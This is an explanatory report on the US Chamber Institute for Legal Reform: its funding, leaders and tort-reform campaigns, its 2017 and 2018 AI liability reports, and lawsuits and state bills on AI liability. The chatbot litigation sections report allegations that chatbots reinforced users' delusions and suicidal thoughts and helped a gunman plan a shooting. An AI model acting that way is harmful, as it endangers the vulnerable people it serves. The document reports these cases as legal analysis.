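# The US Chamber Institute for Legal Reform and AI Liability

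## The Institute, its leaders and its case for limiting lawsuits

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce Institute for Legal Reform (ILR, or "the Institute") is the arm of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce ("the Chamber") that works to limit lawsuits against business. The Chamber is a Washington federation of companies, local chambers and trade associations. The Institute deals mainly with tort law, which lets people harmed by another's wrongful act sue for compensation. It seeks tort reform, meaning changes to the law that limit who can sue, on what grounds or for how much. Its usual opponents are the plaintiffs' bar, the lawyers who represent the people suing, often for a share of any money won.

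The U.S. Chamber Institute for Legal Reform took up AI early, in its "Torts of the Future" reports of 2017 and 2018, but AI is a small part of its work. In 2025 the menu on its *Our Leadership* page listed eleven issues, including asbestos, class actions and data privacy, but not AI.

### Legal form and money

The Institute dates from 1998, according to Intellispect's *US Chamber Institute for Legal Reform*, a database entry drawn from tax returns. For two decades it was a separate nonprofit with its own board, classed for tax purposes as a business league. It had 31 employees in 2020. ProPublica's *U S Chamber Institute For Legal Reform*, a page in its archive of nonprofit returns, lists revenue of between about $41 million and $45 million in every year from 2011 to 2019, nearly all of it from contributions.

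Only 96 donors provided the Institute's $43.6 million in 2012, with a median gift of $250,000, according to Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group. The Chamber had 1,523 itemised donors that year and a median gift of $20,000.

The Institute's separate returns stop in November 2020. In the last one, revenue drops to $9.8 million and net assets fall from $29.9 million to zero. The Chamber's 2020 *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* lists the Institute's president on the Chamber's payroll and omits the Institute from the list of related organisations. The Chamber most likely absorbed the Institute at the end of 2020. If so, the Institute's budget is now part of the budget of the Chamber, which had revenue of $229.7 million in 2020. The Chamber's return leaves the spending lines for individual programmes blank, so it doesn't show the Institute's budget separately.

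### Three presidents

Lisa Rickard ran the Institute from 2003 to the end of 2019 and was also an executive vice president of the Chamber. Under her, the Institute lobbied state governments directly. For example, the Wisconsin Ethics Commission's *U.S. Chamber Institute for Legal Reform* entry names her as chief executive and lists the state's false claims act (a law against defrauding the government) among the Institute's interests.

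Harold Kim, her chief operating officer, became president on 1 January 2020, as the U.S. Chamber of Commerce had announced. He had been a litigator at the law firm Patton Boggs before joining the staff of the Senate Judiciary Committee, where he was chief civil counsel when Congress passed the Class Action Fairness Act of 2005. The act moved many large class actions from state courts to federal ones. Kim then handled Senate relations for George W. Bush's White House. He left the Institute's presidency in 2024 and is now an executive vice president of the Chamber, according to the Chamber's profile *Harold Kim*.

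Stephen Waguespack came to the Institute from Louisiana politics. According to the Chamber's profile *Stephen Waguespack*, he was chief of staff to Governor Bobby Jindal, then led the Louisiana Association of Business and Industry for ten years, and finished third in the 2023 race for governor. The Chamber hired him as special counsel in January 2024 (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2024), and an early version of its *Institute for Legal Reform* page lists him as interim president. He was president by November 2024 and still held the post on 19 October 2026, when the Chamber quoted him as president in *U.S. Chamber Institute for Legal Reform Releases New Report* (2026).

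He is also the Chamber's senior vice president for state and local advocacy, so he runs both the Institute and the Chamber's work in the states, where most tort law is made.

### From commissioned report to bill

The U.S. Chamber Institute for Legal Reform's basic method is to pay specialists for reports and present them to legislators. For example, the winter issue of its research newsletter, *ILR Research Review* (2026), covers a paper on Indiana's liability laws by two lawyers at Shook, Hardy & Bacon and another by two lawyers at Skadden, Arps, Slate, Meagher & Flom on mass arbitration, in which lawyers file thousands of individual claims at once. Both firms defend companies in court. The newsletter pairs each paper with a current event it could influence. It pairs the Indiana paper with House Bill 1417, which would have narrowed public nuisance suits (claims over harm to the public at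 large, which cities and states have used against whole industries). The bill did not get beyond the Indiana House in 2026, and the Institute expects it to return in 2027.

The Institute's last separate tax return, as Intellispect reproduces it, shows that in 2020 the Institute paid Shook, Hardy & Bacon $266,054 for policy consulting and Skadden $232,590 for legal research. It also spent $2.6 million on outside lobbyists. The Institute told the tax authorities that it had promoted the selection of "pro-legal reform judges and other public officials".

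The reports are closer to a lawyer's brief than to disinterested scholarship, though this doesn't make them wrong. A defence firm has little reason to look for liability rules that work well.

Trucking is the most recent full example. The Institute's paper "Roadblock", which the Chamber summarises in *The Trucking Litigation Problem and How to Fix It* (2026), reviews 334 verdicts and settlements from June 2023 to July 2026 and proposes reforms. The Chamber's press release gives an average award of $16.8 million and a median of $2.15 million. The average is almost eight times the median because a few very large awards raise it. The release also points readers to a Senate bill against staged accidents.

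Another long-running campaign concerns litigation funding, in which outside investors pay for a lawsuit in return for part of the proceeds. In November 2026 the Chamber's letter *Coalition Support for H.R. 2675* urged the House to pass a bill that would require disclosure of foreign funding in federal cases. The Institute also commissions research on how plaintiffs' lawyers recruit clients and build their cases.

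### What a plaintiff has to prove

Most disputes over liability, including those over AI, depend on a few legal ideas. To prove negligence, the injured person must show that the defendant owed them reasonable care, failed to take it and thereby caused the harm. Under strict liability, the defendant must pay for the harm even if they were not careless.

Product liability, the liability of makers and sellers for harm caused by defective products, mixes the two. The law recognises three kinds of defect:

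- A manufacturing defect is a fault in making one unit, such as a single cracked brake disc. Liability here is strict in the full sense.
- A design defect is a fault in how the product was planned, and so it is present in every unit. Many courts ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have avoided the harm.
- A warning defect is a failure to tell users about a risk that the maker knew of or should have known of.

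In design and warning cases, the test is closer to negligence because it depends on what a sensible maker would have done. This applies to most claims that a program itself is defective, since copies of a program are identical and such claims will usually be about design or warnings.

Some claims rest on a statute instead. A private right of action lets individuals, not only the government, sue over a breach of a statute. Legislatures sometimes add statutory damages, which let the plaintiff collect a fixed sum for each violation or person without proving the amount of any loss. When a product has many users, even small sums can quickly add up to a large total.

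Preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law. Since tort law is mostly state law, a preemptive federal statute can eliminate a whole category of claims before any court considers the plaintiffs' injuries. The Institute's newsletter describes a pending case in which Maryland municipalities sued energy companies over climate change on several state-law theories, including failure to warn. The companies argued that federal law preempts the claims.

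### Counting the cost of lawsuits

The Institute's economic case rests on a series of studies by the Brattle Group, an economics consultancy. The first edition, *Costs and Compensation of the U.S. Tort System* (2018), defined the system's cost as all judgments and settlements plus the legal and administrative costs of reaching them, so the total includes compensation to injured people. The estimates come mainly from liability insurance data, with additions for firms that insure themselves, and so capture private settlements that court records miss.

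Using this definition, the U.S. Chamber Institute for Legal Reform (2022) put tort costs at $443 billion for 2020. The Chamber's *Tort Costs in America* (2024) put them at $529 billion for 2022, or 2.1% of US output and more than $4,200 per household. The total grew by 7.1% a year between 2016 and 2022, while the economy grew by 5.4% and prices by 3.4%, according to a summary by CLM, an association of insurance claims professionals. The Institute's *Tort Costs for Small Businesses* (2023) reported that liability per dollar of revenue was more than seven times higher for firms with under $1 million in revenue than for firms with over $50 million.

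These numbers are meant for use in legislatures. When the 2024 edition came out, Waguespack told high-cost states in a U.S. Chamber of Commerce statement to consider caps on damages and limits on lawsuit advertising. By September 2025, the growth figures were on the Minnesota legislature's website, in *The Cost of Legal System Abuse* (2025).

#### The commercial vehicle study

In *Tort Costs in America*, McKnight, Hinton and colleagues (October 2025) modelled what the economy would gain if some of these costs disappeared. They looked at trucks and other commercial vehicles, such as delivery vans and company fleets.

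They started from each state's tort costs in 2022, which totaled about $15 billion for trucking and $51 billion for the other vehicles. They then lowered every state's costs per $1,000 of revenue to those of the cheapest state, which was North Dakota for trucking, at $25, and Wisconsin for the rest, at "approximately $1". (Their state table lists $0.53 for Wisconsin, which fits the size of the resulting cut much better.) This lowers the 2022 total by about $29 billion.

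The lower costs go into a computable general equilibrium model, a system of equations covering every state, 71 industries and five household income groups. The model calculates the prices at which supply equals demand in each market, households spend what they earn and firms just cover their costs. The gain is the difference between the economy with and without the cut, assuming tort costs would otherwise keep rising 6.7% a year above inflation until 2034.

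The result is $523 billion of extra output over ten years, or $52.3 billion a year, and 5.7 million jobs. The jobs figure is also a ten-year total, so it is apparently a sum of yearly effects, not 5.7 million more people in work by 2034. McKnight and colleagues report that each extra $1 million of tort costs is associated with $2 million less output.

That last figure deserves some suspicion because the ratio is based on trucking costs alone, which are less than a quarter of the costs in the study. It also seems inconsistent with the study's own state table, where the average is 1.25 and only Nevada and Louisiana are above 2. The claim that reform would cut food inflation "by up to 15%" is similarly weak because it compares food prices that would be 0.45% lower in 2034 with a typical year's food inflation of 2.9%.

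The benchmark is a bigger problem. Treating North Dakota's costs as something New Jersey could reach through tort reform assumes that the gap between the two states is mostly due to differences in law, but traffic, wages and medical prices differ too. McKnight and colleagues acknowledge that they do not try to show which policies would produce the reduction.

#### Compensation and deterrence

Critics have a more basic objection to all studies of this kind. The Center for Justice & Democracy's *False, Inflated Drivel* (2022), a response to the Institute's 2022 edition, argues that money passing from a wrongdoer's insurer to a victim is a transfer, not a cost, because someone bears the loss from a crash either way and compensation only determines who. The Center, a consumer group that exists to defend the right to sue, adds that car accident claims make up 44% of the total, though most settle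 without a lawyer, and that the figures include insurers' overhead and profits. It also objects that the Institute leaves out deterrence, the injuries prevented because companies fear being sued.

The Economic Policy Institute, a left-leaning think tank, made the same complaint about the consultancy Tillinghast-Towers Perrin before the Institute's series began. The consultancy acknowledged that lawsuits deter unsafe products but never estimated by how much.

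The Center is right that the headline totals include transfers, since the $4,200 per household includes money that households receive. The Institute has a better argument about overhead. When the 2022 edition appeared, Kim said through the U.S. Chamber of Commerce that "cost does not equal value" when only 53 cents of each dollar reach plaintiffs. Justia's *The Costs and Benefits of Tort Liability*, an older primer, gives a lower figure of 46 cents and puts overhead in state workers' compensation programmes at about 20%. So the tort system looks like an expensive way to deliver compensation. But a cap on damages is an odd remedy for high overhead, since it cuts the award itself.

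The transfer objection has much less force against the 2025 vehicle study, which came out three years after the Center's critique. McKnight and colleagues state that they subtract claimants' lost compensation and lawyers' lost income. But their model omits deterrence. If the threat of a lawsuit makes a haulage company fix its brakes or rest its drivers, then weaker liability means more crashes, which victims and their health insurers pay for. In the model, tort costs fall by 40% or more with no change in road safety.

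McKnight and colleagues nearly concede the point in an endnote, where they acknowledge that litigation may have a social value that "may eclipse the dollar value of its modeled impact on U.S. GDP". The Institute included the $52.3 billion and $2 million figures in its winter 2026 newsletter summary of the study but omitted this caveat.

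## The Institute's first reports on AI liability, 2017 and 2018

The Institute covers AI liability most fully in two reports by lawyers at Shook, Hardy & Bacon, the defence firm whose lawyers also wrote the Institute's Indiana paper. The first, *Torts of the Future* (2017), by Silverman, Goldberg and Wilson, covers driverless cars, commercial drones, private space travel, the sharing economy and connected devices. AI is not one of its five topics, but driverless cars and connected devices raise many of the same questions.

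### Driverless cars and connected devices

A crash between two human drivers is usually a negligence case. If the car drives itself, the injured person may sue the manufacturer instead. In February 2017 the national association of plaintiffs' lawyers suggested holding manufacturers strictly liable for every crash their driverless cars caused. Silverman and colleagues sided with scholars who would keep negligence. A court would then ask whether the car's manoeuvre, such as merging in front of a bus at a given speed and distance, was careless in the circumstances, not whether its software was badly designed. Their main argument was that driverless cars could cut accidents by up to 90%, according to forecasts they cited, so more people would die if liability delayed the cars.

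They also discussed paying victims without a finding of fault, through no-fault insurance or a fund like the federal one for vaccine injuries, which is funded by a tax of 75 cents a dose. They thought Congress should consider combining either scheme with preemption of state tort claims, if comprehensive federal safety regulation came with it. Injured people would lose the right to sue but would no longer have to prove fault. The idea is not among the principles that close the report.

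For connected devices, the dispute was about timing. Courts traditionally judge a design as it stood when the product was sold. Because makers can update connected devices remotely, Silverman and colleagues expected plaintiffs' lawyers to ask courts to judge designs continuously and to demand warnings and fixes for a product's whole life. The Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American law, already recognises a duty to warn after sale, but only if all of these hold:

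- the seller knows or should know of a substantial risk
- the seller can identify the users, who are probably unaware of it
- a warning can reach them effectively
- the risk justifies the burden of warning them.

The authors wanted courts to keep such limits.

### The 2018 chapter on AI

*Torts of the Future II* (2018) has a separate chapter on AI, mostly about robots in factories, hospitals and homes. Silverman, Wilson and Goggans, all of Shook, Hardy & Bacon, wrote the report. Robert McKenna, a partner at the law firm Orrick and a former attorney general of Washington State, collaborated on it.

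The paper argues that existing law has coped well so far. After a machine killed a worker at a Michigan car plant in 1979, a jury awarded $10 million against the manufacturer. Such deaths are rare, accounting for about one of the roughly 5,000 workplace deaths each year. Suits over surgical robots are mostly ordinary malpractice and product claims because a surgeon controls the machine. However, the paper objects to a 2017 ruling in which Washington's Supreme Court required the maker of a surgical robot to warn the hospital, because traditionally a warning to the doctor was enough.

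Silverman and colleagues then turn to machines that learn. Most state courts judge a design by weighing its benefits against its risks, while others ask what consumers would expect. They prefer weighing because jurors can only guess what a consumer expects of a very complex product. Consumers may expect more or less safety than the technology allows, and may not consider how a design must perform across many situations. This criticism is reasonable, but weighing also tends to favour defendants, since the plaintiff will usually need engineering experts to show that a better design existed.

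The paper next considers products that change after sale. Courts look for a manufacturing defect in the product's condition at the time of sale. Two identical robots may behave differently after a year in different homes, but if both met their specifications when sold, neither had a manufacturing defect. The paper is more tentative about design defects, stating that "AI products are designed to self-modify during use" and that this may preclude a design claim. Courts might then apply negligence, asking whether the robot's action was reasonably foreseeable and whether due care would have prevented it.

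The owner might be liable too, and the authors offer three analogies:

- **Agents.** A person is bound by contracts that an authorised agent makes. A smart refrigerator that orders food might bind its owner in the same way. In 2004 a federal appeals court held a company to website terms that its automated search program had triggered.
- **Employees.** An employer pays for harm that an employee wrongfully causes on the job. The authors' example is a pizza delivery drone that hits utility wires and falls on someone.
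- **Pets.** In most states an owner is strictly liable for an attack if they knew that the animal was vicious. Otherwise they have a general duty to prevent injuries. The authors think this approach might strike an appropriate balance for robots.

Sometimes neither the maker nor the owner of an AI will be liable. Silverman and colleagues say one option is to accept this, because tort law compensates people only when someone else's wrongful action caused their injury. Another is to make the AI itself a legal person, like a corporation, so that it could own property, sign contracts and carry insurance. In February 2017 the European Parliament passed a non-binding resolution asking the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons". Silverman and colleagues take no firm position, but they suggest that AI's ability to create intellectual property may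 justify giving it some rights.

Making an AI system a legal person would not by itself ensure that anyone is compensated. Lior (2024) points out in *Holding AI Accountable* that AI systems have no money of their own. Someone else would have to fund the insurance.

### A robot that drops a patient

One accident the authors mention is a robot dropping a sick person while moving them from a bed to a wheelchair. They do not work through the case, but their theories give quite different results if, for example, the robot met its specifications when sold, learned over several months to lift faster, and then dropped the patient.

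| Theory | What the result depends on | Who bears the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing defect | The robot's condition at sale, which was fine | The patient |
| Design defect, weighing risks and benefits | Whether a fixed limit on lifting speed was a reasonable alternative, and whether self-modification rules out the claim | The maker if the claim succeeds, otherwise the patient |
| Design defect, consumer expectations | Whether consumers expect a lifting robot not to drop people | Probably the maker |
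| Failure to warn | Whether the maker adequately warned of the risk | The maker if it did not |
| Negligence by the maker | Whether the maker could have foreseen the fall and prevented it with due care | The maker if so, otherwise the patient |
| Owner as employer | Whether the robot was doing its job and lifted carelessly | The owner, such as a care company |
| Owner as pet keeper | Whether the owner knew of earlier dangerous lifts, or was careless | The owner if so, otherwise the patient |
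| Robot as legal person | Whether the robot has insurance | The insurer, up to the policy limit |

The agency analogy is missing from the table because the authors use it for contracts, not injuries.

The theories about owners do not help a patient who bought the robot herself, since she would be suing herself. Her main target is the maker, but the self-modification argument protects the maker. The maker could also argue that she altered the robot or used it for a task it was not built for.

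### Is learning part of the design?

A plaintiff can accept the time-of-sale rule and still argue that the robot's design was defective when the maker sold it, because the design allowed a lifting robot to learn to lift dangerously. The robot could already learn at that point, and the maker had chosen what it could learn from, how far its behaviour could drift and which limits it could not override. The plaintiff could propose the same robot with a fixed speed limit as the alternative design.

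Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, makes a related argument about foreseeability. Courts can ask whether a company could have foreseen the specific failure or only the general type of failure. She favours the general question because AI companies sell systems that they know may pursue goals other than the ones people gave them. Otherwise, she warns, companies could use this unpredictability to escape liability altogether. Her point about knowingly selling an unpredictable system also applies to design defects, though she isn't writing about them, and it would help the patient with a negligence claim.

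The Institute's own 2017 report also supports the objection. In it, Silverman and colleagues expected product claims over hacked devices to depend on whether a feasible alternative design would have avoided the vulnerability. It's hard to see why a dangerous capacity to learn should be treated differently from a dangerous vulnerability to hacking.

The self-modification argument is stronger when training by the owner caused the behaviour, because this resembles altering a product after sale. Plaintiffs must also prove their case. The law firm Arnold & Porter, in *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* (2026), lists injury, causation and feasible alternative design as continuing limits on suits against AI companies. These are reasons for some design claims to fail, but they don't justify courts excluding all of them.

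### The eleven principles

The 2018 report ends with eleven principles, six on liability and five on regulation. In summary:

1. Traditional liability law is adequate for most claims, and legislatures should not create new private rights of action for emerging technologies. (The authors' cautionary example is Illinois's biometric privacy law.)
2. Courts should not expand the common law, including product liability, in response to new products.
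3. Courts should dismiss suits over speculative fears of future harm.
4. Legislators should adopt reasonable limits on liability where it threatens a technology's viability.
5. Courts should consider whether federal regulation preempts state law.
6. Courts should be wary of attempts to regulate through litigation.
7. Policymakers should not respond to concerns with reflexive bans or unduly burdensome requirements.
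8. Agencies should not regulate on the basis of speculative risks.
9. States and cities should hold back when federal agencies have acted or are actively considering an issue.
10. Governments should develop rules with stakeholders who understand the technology.
11. Businesses recognise that promoting safety is in their own interest.

Only the fourth is a direct request for less liability than the law already imposes. The example given is Georgia's law limiting the liability of private spaceflight companies. The first, second and sixth would mostly stop liability from growing, and the third would screen out suits without actual harm. The fifth could remove state claims entirely, depending on the federal law. The 2017 version was more explicit and named tort claims among the state laws that courts might find preempted. The remaining five concern regulation, though the ninth would also leave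 plaintiffs fewer state statutes to sue under.

The U.S. Chamber Institute for Legal Reform lists four of the eleven on its page for the report, starting with the adequacy of traditional law, which is hard to reconcile with the AI chapter. If traditional product liability may not cover products that modify themselves, and courts should not expand it, then injured people bear more of the loss. Lior also thinks existing tort law can handle AI, but her reason is that courts can apply it flexibly enough to hold AI companies responsible.

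### What courts have done

In the first reported suit against the maker of a self-driving car, a motorcyclist who had collided with a Chevrolet Bolt sued General Motors for negligence alone, as if the car were a careless driver. The case fitted the expectations of Silverman and colleagues, who cite it as evidence that traditional law is adequate.

Chatbots have raised a different problem, most notably in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a case in the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida. Megan Garcia sued the company, its two founders and Google after her 14-year-old son, a heavy user of the company's chatbot characters, died by suicide in February 2024. The defendants argued that the First Amendment barred her claims and that the app was a service, not a product.

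In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the suit proceed. Courts generally do not treat words and ideas as products, so she separated the content of the conversations from the design of the app. Garcia had complained that the app did not confirm users' ages, had no reporting mechanism, did not let users exclude indecent content and gave its characters human mannerisms. Conway held that the app was a product for claims arising from defects like these. She also allowed the negligence claim, because releasing the app had created a foreseeable risk that the defendants could control, and she accepted that Google might be liable as the maker of a component.

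At this stage Conway had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true, so she did not decide whether the app was defective or caused the death. *New Trends in Potential Liabilities of Generative AI Developers and Providers* (Rinkerman, 2026) reports that she refused to certify an early appeal in July 2025 and that the parties announced a settlement in January 2026. The case therefore never reached a jury or an appeal court.

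The 2018 report discussed whether a digital design file for 3D printing counts as a product, but it did not discuss the same question for AI, presumably because its writers were thinking of robots. Whether a chatbot counts as a product has since become a central dispute. The proposed federal AI LEAD Act would settle it by classing AI systems as products.

Self-modification played no part in Conway's product analysis. Garcia had alleged that even characters customised by users relied mainly on the company's programming and training data, which would make the self-modification argument difficult to use. Conway mentioned legal personhood only in a footnote, writing that the chatbot is not a "person" with rights under the Bill of Rights.

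Her ruling fits the Institute's first principle, since she used existing law, but it fits the second less well. The older legal authorities she cited give physical objects such as cars and chairs as examples of products, and she relied partly on a Florida trial court's decision that Lyft's app was a product. A defence lawyer could fairly call this an expansion. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, the law professor Eric Goldman predicted that the ruling would encourage more suits, which might eventually fail or overwhelm the AI industry.

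More suits did follow. In February 2026 the Superior Court of California in San Francisco coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI as *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). According to the National Law Review, the plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and suicidal thoughts, and that OpenAI rushed it to market without adequate safety testing. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) recounts that the plaintiffs in one of these cases, *Raine*, argue that ChatGPT was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect. The Institute's authors distrust this test. In April 2026 a federal judge refused to pause a separate suit, *Lyons v. OpenAI*, while state cases continued, as the Daily Journal reported in *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). Both orders are procedural and leave open whether ChatGPT is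 a product.

Defendants have made arguments similar to those in the Institute's reports. In May 2026 Google argued that product liability is unsuited to chatbots' "dynamic outputs", according to Mealey's *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (2026). Google's argument resembles the self-modification argument, although a program can vary its answers without modifying itself.

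OpenAI faces several suits over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. One complaint alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman's delusions and helped him plan the attack. In September 2026 OpenAI replied that it could not have known his plans and had no duty to warn, Law360 reported in *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. In October it added that ChatGPT cannot be a product, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*.

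Silverman and colleagues likewise wrote in their 2018 chapter on virtual reality that tort law does not generally require companies to prevent other people's crimes. But they acknowledged an exception for a defendant whose own actions exposed someone to a high risk of harm. If the plaintiffs can prove that ChatGPT helped plan the shooting, they have a good argument that the exception applies.

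## Private lawsuits under state AI laws, 2024 to 2026

The suits against chatbot companies rely mostly on ordinary tort law, which requires plaintiffs to prove harm. A statute can remove that requirement. As states began to write AI laws, business groups and their critics argued over whether individuals should be able to sue over violations or only the state attorney general should enforce the law.

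The Institute has long opposed new private rights of action, but none of the four reports that Waguespack introduced in *From the Top* (2026) is about AI. The Chamber's technology staff made the objections to particular AI bills, and a think tank made the fullest argument against private AI suits. The Institute's reports on other industries show how it thinks a new issue turns into mass litigation.

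### The plaintiffs' playbook

The Institute for Legal Reform's *Municipality Litigation* (2025) is about cities, counties and school districts that sue the same companies, usually through plaintiffs' lawyers. The Institute identifies six tactics:

1. Pick companies that are already unpopular or under investigation.
2. Build a public story that the industry knew of the harm and hid it, partly through advertising that also recruits clients.
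3. File so many claims that the companies would rather settle than fight.
4. Sue in courts that tend to favour plaintiffs.
5. Use broad legal theories, especially public nuisance.
6. Rely on new or weak science.

None of the seven case studies is about AI. The closest is about social media, where plaintiffs object to design features that keep children using the apps. A school district could make a similar complaint about a chatbot. By June 2022, the law firm Morgan & Morgan was running Facebook advertisements aimed at people who knew a child harmed by social media. More than 1,500 suits went to one federal judge in California, and over 800 local government bodies joined them. The Institute objects that the studies behind the suits mostly show correlation, with little evidence that social media caused the children's problems.

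The judge let various negligence and nuisance claims continue. But even in this case, which the Institute treats as a model of the playbook, the judge dismissed nuisance claims from states whose highest courts had limited that theory.

The Institute wants states to stop local governments from suing over statewide issues, or to make them get the attorney general's permission before hiring outside lawyers, as Texas and Louisiana do. It also wants narrower nuisance laws, limits on where plaintiffs can sue, disclosure of lawyers' fees and outside funding, and stricter tests for expert evidence.

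Another of the Institute's proposals, which would matter more for AI, would require plaintiffs to show both that a product's warnings were inadequate and that the product itself was defective. Either is usually enough now. Under the proposal, parents who proved that a chatbot company had concealed a known danger could still lose their product claim if they could not also prove a defect in the chatbot.

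The opioid cases are the Institute's main evidence that this kind of litigation hurts the people it is meant to help. More than 3,000 governments sued, and the Institute argues that bargaining among them delayed relief while lawyers' fees used up money for treatment. The complaint about delay is fair, but the fees look small relative to the settlements. The pool for plaintiffs' firms was $2.13 billion out of $46 billion, or under 5%.

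Local governments also have their own losses. The Bloomberg Tax opinion piece *Municipal Governments Have a Duty to Sue in Large Tort Cases* gives the example of school districts that hire extra counsellors because of social media. An attorney general who settles for the whole state may not pass the money on to local governments.

### Mass arbitration

Many companies' terms require customers to take disputes to arbitration, a private hearing that replaces a court case, and forbid class actions. Lawyers respond by recruiting thousands of people, often online, for a mass arbitration. Pincus, Parasharami and colleagues (2023) explained in *Mass Arbitration Shakedown*, written for the Institute, that the company owes fees as soon as the claims are filed and cannot recover them even if it wins. At $1,000 a claim, for example, 10,000 claims would cost the company $10 million before an arbitrator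 considered any of them.

The tactic began with wage claims in 2018 and 2019 and has since spread to claims under privacy statutes, according to the National Law Review. A chatbot company with an arbitration clause would be an obvious target if a state AI law entitled each user to a fixed sum.

*Private Power, Public Harm* (McTigue and Slawe, 2025) updated the Institute's research. It describes lawyers who barely check claims and seldom speak to their clients, some of whom are confused about what they have signed up for. The remedies it proposes include court scrutiny of frivolous claims, stricter enforcement of lawyers' ethics rules, disclosure of litigation funding and different fee schedules. It also advises companies to write better arbitration clauses.

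Public Citizen's *Mass Arbitration of Individual Claims* blames the companies instead, calling mass arbitration the inevitable result of forcing people out of court. This argument is hard to answer because companies chose individual arbitration partly to avoid class actions, and they could allow class actions again if thousands of individual claims are worse for them. But filing fake or unchecked claims is an abuse regardless of who wrote the contract.

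### Illinois's biometric privacy law

The Institute's guide for state legislators, *101 Ways to Improve State Legal Systems* (Silverman and Appel, 2024), covers private rights of action more directly. Silverman and Appel, colleagues at Shook, Hardy & Bacon, advise legislators to reject new ones that offer statutory damages and lawyers' fees, because these encourage suits over technical breaches. They suggest giving companies a chance to fix a violation first. They also want statutes to state whether individuals can sue, so that courts do not infer a right the legislature never intended. The Institute notes in the guide that it does not necessarily endorse every option.

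The Institute's main cautionary example is Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008. The act requires companies to give notice and get consent before they collect fingerprints, face scans and similar data, so it applies to AI systems that recognise faces. Individuals can sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation or $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one.

Two rulings by the Illinois Supreme Court made the act much more expensive for companies. In 2019, in a case about a theme park that had taken a boy's thumbprint, the court held that plaintiffs did not need to show harm beyond the violation. In 2023, in a case against the restaurant chain White Castle, it held that every scan was a separate violation.

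Suppose an app scans the faces of 10,000 users without proper consent, 100 times each:

| Counting rule | At $1,000 per violation | At $5,000 per violation |
|---|---|---|
| One violation per user | $10 million | $50 million |
| One violation per scan | $1 billion | $5 billion |

White Castle, with about 9,500 affected employees, faced potential damages of $17 billion.

In 2024 the Illinois legislature largely reversed the second ruling. A company that repeatedly collects the same person's data now owes that person at most one recovery, which would cut White Castle's exposure to between $9.5 million and $47.5 million. The legislature kept the private right of action and did not require plaintiffs to prove harm.

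The 2019 ruling led to many more suits, but published counts differ. Silverman and Appel report 153 class actions in the following six months, almost as many as in the previous decade. The think tank paper discussed below gives 134 cases in the following year, up from nine the year before. A full year can't have fewer cases than its first six months, so the two counts must cover different sets of cases.

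Silverman and Appel prefer privacy laws that only public officials can enforce. They list 15 states that have passed such laws since 2020. They also recommend protecting companies that follow a recognised security programme, as Ohio does for data breaches.

### The Progressive Policy Institute's argument

Goldberg and Hansen applied this reasoning to AI in their October 2025 paper, *Artificial Intelligence, Not Artificial Litigation*. They wrote it for the Progressive Policy Institute, a think tank close to centrist Democrats, so it does not state the position of the Institute for Legal Reform. But Goldberg also co-wrote *Torts of the Future* for the Institute for Legal Reform in 2017. Goldberg runs Shook, Hardy & Bacon's Washington office, and Hansen works in the firm's privacy and AI group.

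Goldberg and Hansen argue that governments should enforce AI regulations and that private lawyers should sue only to compensate injured people. They say AI makes this division more important because it is often unclear who caused an error. For example, if an AI system produces a discriminatory insurance contract, the fault may lie with the developer, the insurer that deployed the system or the person using it. An attorney general can investigate before deciding whether anyone deserves a penalty, but Goldberg and Hansen argue that a private lawyer has a financial reason to sue before investigating.

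They also think that injured people can already sue under laws against discrimination, fraud and deceptive trade practices. One of their examples is *Mobley v. Workday*, a case about alleged discrimination by AI software that screens job applicants.

Most of the Institute's evidence comes from statutes other than state AI laws. The federal law on unwanted calls and texts allows damages of up to $1,500 per call or text, and plaintiffs filed 2,788 cases under it in 2024, 67% more than in 2023. One jury verdict led to damages of $925 million, although an appeals court ordered a review of whether damages that large violated the defendant's constitutional rights. In California, lawyers once sued car dealers for writing "APR" instead of "annual percentage rate". Voters ended many such suits in 2004 by requiring plaintiffs to have lost money or property.

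Federal courts already require a concrete injury, but state courts don't have to follow that rule. Goldberg and Hansen overstate one of the federal precedents, *Spokeo v. Robins* (2016), a case about false information on a people-search website. They write that the Supreme Court held that the suit should be dismissed, but the Court sent it back to the appeals court, which allowed it to proceed in 2017.

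Their figures on who benefits from the Illinois act are also misleading. They cite a study by Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group separate from the US Chamber, which found that plaintiffs received $506 on average and their lawyers $11.5 million. This compares one person's payment with what appears to be the fee for a whole case. At $506 each, a class of 50,000 people would receive about $25 million.

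Some of the Institute's proposals would also restrict government enforcement. It wants complete protection for companies that comply with an AI law, and it argues that using AI should not lead to financial penalties unless someone used it maliciously and caused specific harm. Under that standard, an insurer that carelessly used a discriminatory system would not be fined. These limits are difficult to reconcile with the Institute's case for leaving enforcement to the judgment of attorneys general.

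### The Chamber on bills in Nebraska and New York City

The Chamber often objects to AI bills for reasons that have little to do with private lawsuits. Senator Bostar's LB 642 in Nebraska would have regulated high-risk uses of AI, with impact assessments and liability for violations. In *Neb Committee Letter LB642*, Richards (2025), writing for the Chamber, urged a legislative committee not to pass the bill as drafted. He argued that existing law already covers many uses of AI and that nobody had identified the gaps in Nebraska's laws. He also wanted more protection from liability for small businesses acting in good faith. The letter does not mention private rights of action.

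Asking legislators to identify the gaps first is reasonable, but Richards's evidence about small businesses is weaker. He cites a Chamber finding that 98% of them use tools that are "in some way AI-enabled", a category so broad that the figure is little help in judging a bill aimed at high-risk uses. LB 642 had not become law by October 2025, when Goldberg and Hansen wrote that Colorado and Texas were the only states to have enacted major AI bills of this kind.

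The New York City Council considered a much larger package of ten bills at a hearing on 5 October 2026. Tomkowitz (2026) submitted the Chamber's testimony, which covered these proposals:

- **Introduction 2602** would require a third party to validate AI systems before companies could sell or deploy them. The Chamber objected that this could amount to advance approval even for low-risk software, and asked for a risk assessment instead.
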